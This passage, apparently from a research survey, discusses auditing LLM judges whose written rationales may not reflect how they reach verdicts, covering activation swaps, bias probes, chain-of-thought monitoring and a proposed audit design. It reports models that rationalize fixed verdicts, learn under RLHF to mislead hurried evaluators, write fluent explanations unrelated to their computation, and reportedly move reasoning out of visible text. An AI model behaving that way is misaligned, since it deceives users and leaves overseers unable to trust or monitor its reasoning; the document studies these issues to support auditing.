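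Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification. It's hard to tell how strongly without knowing whether the corrupted set includes the 44% that supported the right answer. If it does, a model that followed every justification would score at least 44%. If it doesn't, such a model would score close to zero, and LLaDA's 57.3% would mean that it answered correctly despite most of the bad justifications.

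LLaDA was also wrong more often on true claims (83%) than on false ones (27%). These figures imply that about 29% of the claims were true, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored about 71%. A weak justification may push LLaDA toward "false", whichever verdict the justification supports. In *Why2Speak*, the model similarly reverted to speaking when its reasoning was disturbed. Comparing justifications of equal quality for each verdict would help show whether LLaDA responds to what a justification argues or to how weak it is.

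LLaDA also usually settled on a verdict in its first few steps, before it had finished the justification, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. This looks like rationalization, but accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9% when Devasier kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in 90% of the justification. The model often had the right verdict at first and then abandoned it as errors built up in its justification.

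Both findings can be true because a replacement test measures how the verdict would change if the reasons changed. In an ordinary run, LLaDA settled on its verdict first, so the reasons could barely affect it. When the same model had to produce its reasons first, its verdict depended on them, even when they were bad. A judge could therefore pass a test of causal dependence even if its verdict was already fixed before it wrote anything.

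These results come from single runs of one model, on short justifications with the evidence supplied. An auditor can try the same thing on an ordinary judge by starting the judge's output with the wrong verdict and asking for reasons. A judge that has learned to weigh evidence should object more often than one trained only on outcomes, or at least invent fewer faults. But a judge may comply just because the auditor asked it to defend a position, so compliance alone doesn't prove that it rationalizes its own verdicts.

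### Swapping activations inside a judge

When a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token can't reveal whether the judge decided early. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that such a judge has already committed to a verdict in its written reasons, and the verdict token repeats it. To look for an earlier decision, an auditor needs the judge's *activations*, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

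In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran each of 41 open-weight judges on a pair of answers, then again with their order swapped. They then copied the swapped run's activations just before the verdict, at one depth in the network, into the original run. If the original run's verdict changed, the activations at that depth were enough to change it.

They repeated the swap at ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and looked for the shallowest depth at which it changed the verdict on more than half the pairs. They found such a depth in 39 judges, at a median of 58% of the way through the network. A separate method that tries to read the verdict from the activations first found it at a median of 91%, and later than the swap did in 34 of the 39 judges. The middle layers evidently carry the verdict in a form that later layers can use but a simple decoding method can't read.

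The 58% figure for where these judges decided is approximate, because it rests on only ten depths and a dozen pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram also note that the decision may form gradually over several layers.

A bigger limit for auditing rationales is that depth doesn't show whether the judge decided before or after writing its reasons, because the swap takes place at a single position, just before the verdict. The paper's appendix lists a "CoT pre-commit" value of about 0.80, which could bear on this, but it doesn't explain the measurement.

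The experiments on bias are more useful to an auditor. Turning off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced the judges' position bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a direction in the activations that tracks length. Removing it changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias toward short answers, but the verdicts didn't agree with people any more often.

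An auditor can leave both answers alone and remove only the length signal, which avoids having to find a shorter answer that is equally good. If the verdict then changes and the rationale mentioned only accuracy, the rationale probably left something out. The auditor should also test removing a random direction of the same size, since any interference might change a close verdict.

Finding information in a judge's activations doesn't show that the judge used it to reach its verdict. On a benchmark where the more attractive answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on their activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a better verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between reading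 information from the activations, changing the verdict through them, and showing that the judge used the information to decide, and they demonstrate only the first two.

The same caution applies to *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), which used one run to predict whether swapping the answers would change the verdict. The four judges wrote brief reasoning before giving a verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The classifier could help an auditor choose which pairs to examine, but its predictions don't show why a verdict is unstable.

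*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that models judging whether a piece of reasoning was valid were biased toward accepting the reasoning when its final answer was valid. Replacing that answer's activations with those of an invalid answer reversed more than half of the verdicts and also shifted the models' written justifications. Meta-judges could have the same bias, since they grade rationales for a verdict they may already know is right.

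Nobody seems to have published a forced-verdict test or an activation swap on a judge trained with a rationale reward. The 64 models in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study include the OffsetBias judge but not RationaleRM, R-Align or DECERT.

The closest work uses small models that aren't judges. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to write a rationale and then a claim that a program can check. An extra term in the training objective made the correct label readable from the rationale's activations. On an artificial task, swapping those activations changed the claim in 73 to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the extra term. So training can make a conclusion depend on the activations at the rationale.

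It didn't make the explanations true. On a task about code, the label could be read from the activations 98.6% of the time, but the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. The activations at a sentence can carry information that the sentence doesn't express, which also limited the mask in *CASE*. An audit of the activations alone would have passed these models.

### Do better rationales help people catch mistakes?

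Most auditors will have only the text and a few minutes for each judgment. Wen and colleagues tested people in roughly this position in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF did not make a model's answers to reading and programming tasks correct more often, but people working under a time limit accepted more of the wrong ones. The model had learned to produce answers that earned approval, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

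In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with a model's explanations than with a search engine, and with similar accuracy. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to believe it. Showing them arguments for and against the claim reduced this overreliance.

Neither experiment used a judge trained on a rationale reward, and the effect of such a reward could go either way. Specific reasons should help, because an auditor can check "answer A runs over the 100-character limit" in seconds but can't check "answer A is more engaging" at all. But training also removes contradictions, which often alert a hurried reader. After FaithMATE's training, the model that chose wet brake pads no longer wrote that dry ones grip better.

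An experiment on this should report acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts separately, because the overall rate can be misleading. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time both before and after training. Before training, people accept 90% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. After training, they accept 95% and 60%. Overall acceptance rises from 78% to 86%, but the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong also rises, from 13% to 17%.

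People shouldn't have to rate faithfulness itself. Sun and colleagues left human ratings out of FaithMATE because nobody can trace how billions of parameters produced an answer, so a reader's opinion of its faithfulness may mean little. Readers can still be asked whether the verdict is right and which claims in the rationale are false.

### Judges that think before they write

Many judges now write a *chain of thought*, which the user may never see, before they write a rationale for the reader. A judge might write "A has bullet points, so people will prefer it" in its chain of thought and then "B gets the date wrong" in its rationale. Reading the chain of thought is the auditor's best chance of catching this mismatch, provided that training hasn't made it a less reliable record of the judge's reasons.

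Developers have to decide which text to reward. The thinking is closer to the decision, but rewarding it could discourage candid remarks like the one about bullet points. Even a reward that ignores the content of the thinking can lower faithfulness scores. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to think more briefly did so significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent, which made them harder to predict from any explanation.

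If training rewards only the delivered rationale, the grader does not see the judge's thinking. A weakness of this approach is that the judge may have decided on its verdict before it starts the rationale.

Training the rationale can also change the thinking. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, summarizes an argument by Korbak and colleagues that training a model's final output also shapes its thinking, because largely the same parameters produce both. GRPO affects the thinking more directly because it gives every token in a judgment the same value. If candid thinking usually leads to a candid rationale, and the grader rejects that rationale, GRPO makes both less likely, even though the grader never saw the thinking. Applying the rationale reward only to the rationale's tokens would remove this direct effect but would still change the shared parameters. How much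 this matters for judges is an open question.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Such a rule can be broken by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI became less worried about those particular incidents after analyzing them, and Redwood Research mostly agrees. But OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would make it less useful for monitoring.

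The same policy makes sense for judges. A developer can grade the delivered rationale and reserve the thinking for audits, checking that graders don't receive it. The policy is less useful if models move their reasoning out of the text. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers were concerned that GPT-6 Astra does this more than earlier models.

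### An audit for a judge trained on its rationales

Suppose a developer has trained a judge with R-Align's reward and wants to know what it learned. The judge needs to be compared with a control judge trained from the same starting model, on the same data and for the same number of steps, but with only an outcome reward. Each judge needs at least three training runs, because results in *Why2Speak* varied so much between runs. The auditor chooses the tests before training begins and keeps them from the developer. The tests below use 500 pairs that neither judge has seen.

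The auditor first adds two cues that played no part in training, such as a note that an expert wrote one answer and a closing line that praises the answer's thoroughness. Each cue appears on the better answer in half of the pairs and on the worse one in the other half. The auditor records how often the cue changes the verdict and how often the rationale or the thinking cites the cue as a reason. The auditor also runs some unchanged pairs twice to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. With 500 pairs and a rate near 20%, a difference between two judges has to be about five percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

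The auditor next replaces the rationale with a paraphrase and, separately, with a truthful case for the other answer, as for the controlled bonus described earlier. A third version keeps the original conclusion but gives the opposing reasons, to catch a judge that only copies the conclusion. If the verdict changes in 60% of pairs after the opposing case and in 5% after the paraphrase, the rationale's content accounts for about 55 percentage points of the changes. If the judge thinks before writing its rationale, the auditor should replace the thinking and the rationale separately, because the verdict may depend only on the thinking.

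*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) shows that this kind of control can work. In its experiments, a verifier model read another model's rationales and judged whether an answer was supported. Harmless paraphrases changed the verifier's decision in at most 2.5% of cases, while factual errors changed it in 10 to 22%. The effect was larger when the prompt told the verifier to check the rationale, so the audit should use the judge's normal prompt.

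The internal test checks whether anything besides the rationale's words influences the verdict. The auditor takes a pair in which answer A has bullet points and makes a copy without them. The auditor then inserts the same rationale after both versions and copies the activations at the rationale's tokens from one run into the other. If the verdict changes, information about the bullet points reached it through those activations, even though the words were identical. As a control, the auditor copies activations between two runs of the same version, which should change nothing. Removing the length direction, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, tests whether length is another hidden influence. These tests require the model's weights, so outside auditors of a closed judge would have to rely on the developer.

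Finally, people read a sample of rationales from both judges, including many with wrong verdicts, and decide whether to accept each verdict. They aren't told which judge wrote which rationale.

The results are easier to interpret as a pattern than one at a time:

| Rationale-trained judge compared with the control | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cues matter less, and opposing reasons change more verdicts | It relies more on the reasons it gives |
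| Cues matter as much, but it admits them more often | Its bias remains, and its rationales are more faithful |
| Cues matter as much, it admits them less often, and people accept more wrong verdicts | It has become better at rationalizing |
| Both paraphrases and opposing reasons change more verdicts | It has become less stable |
| Only its grades from the meta-judge differ | It has learned to write for the grader |

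A developer whose judge fails a test will want to train on that test. Doing so may well improve the judge, but the auditor can then no longer use the test, so it's worth keeping a few cues in reserve.
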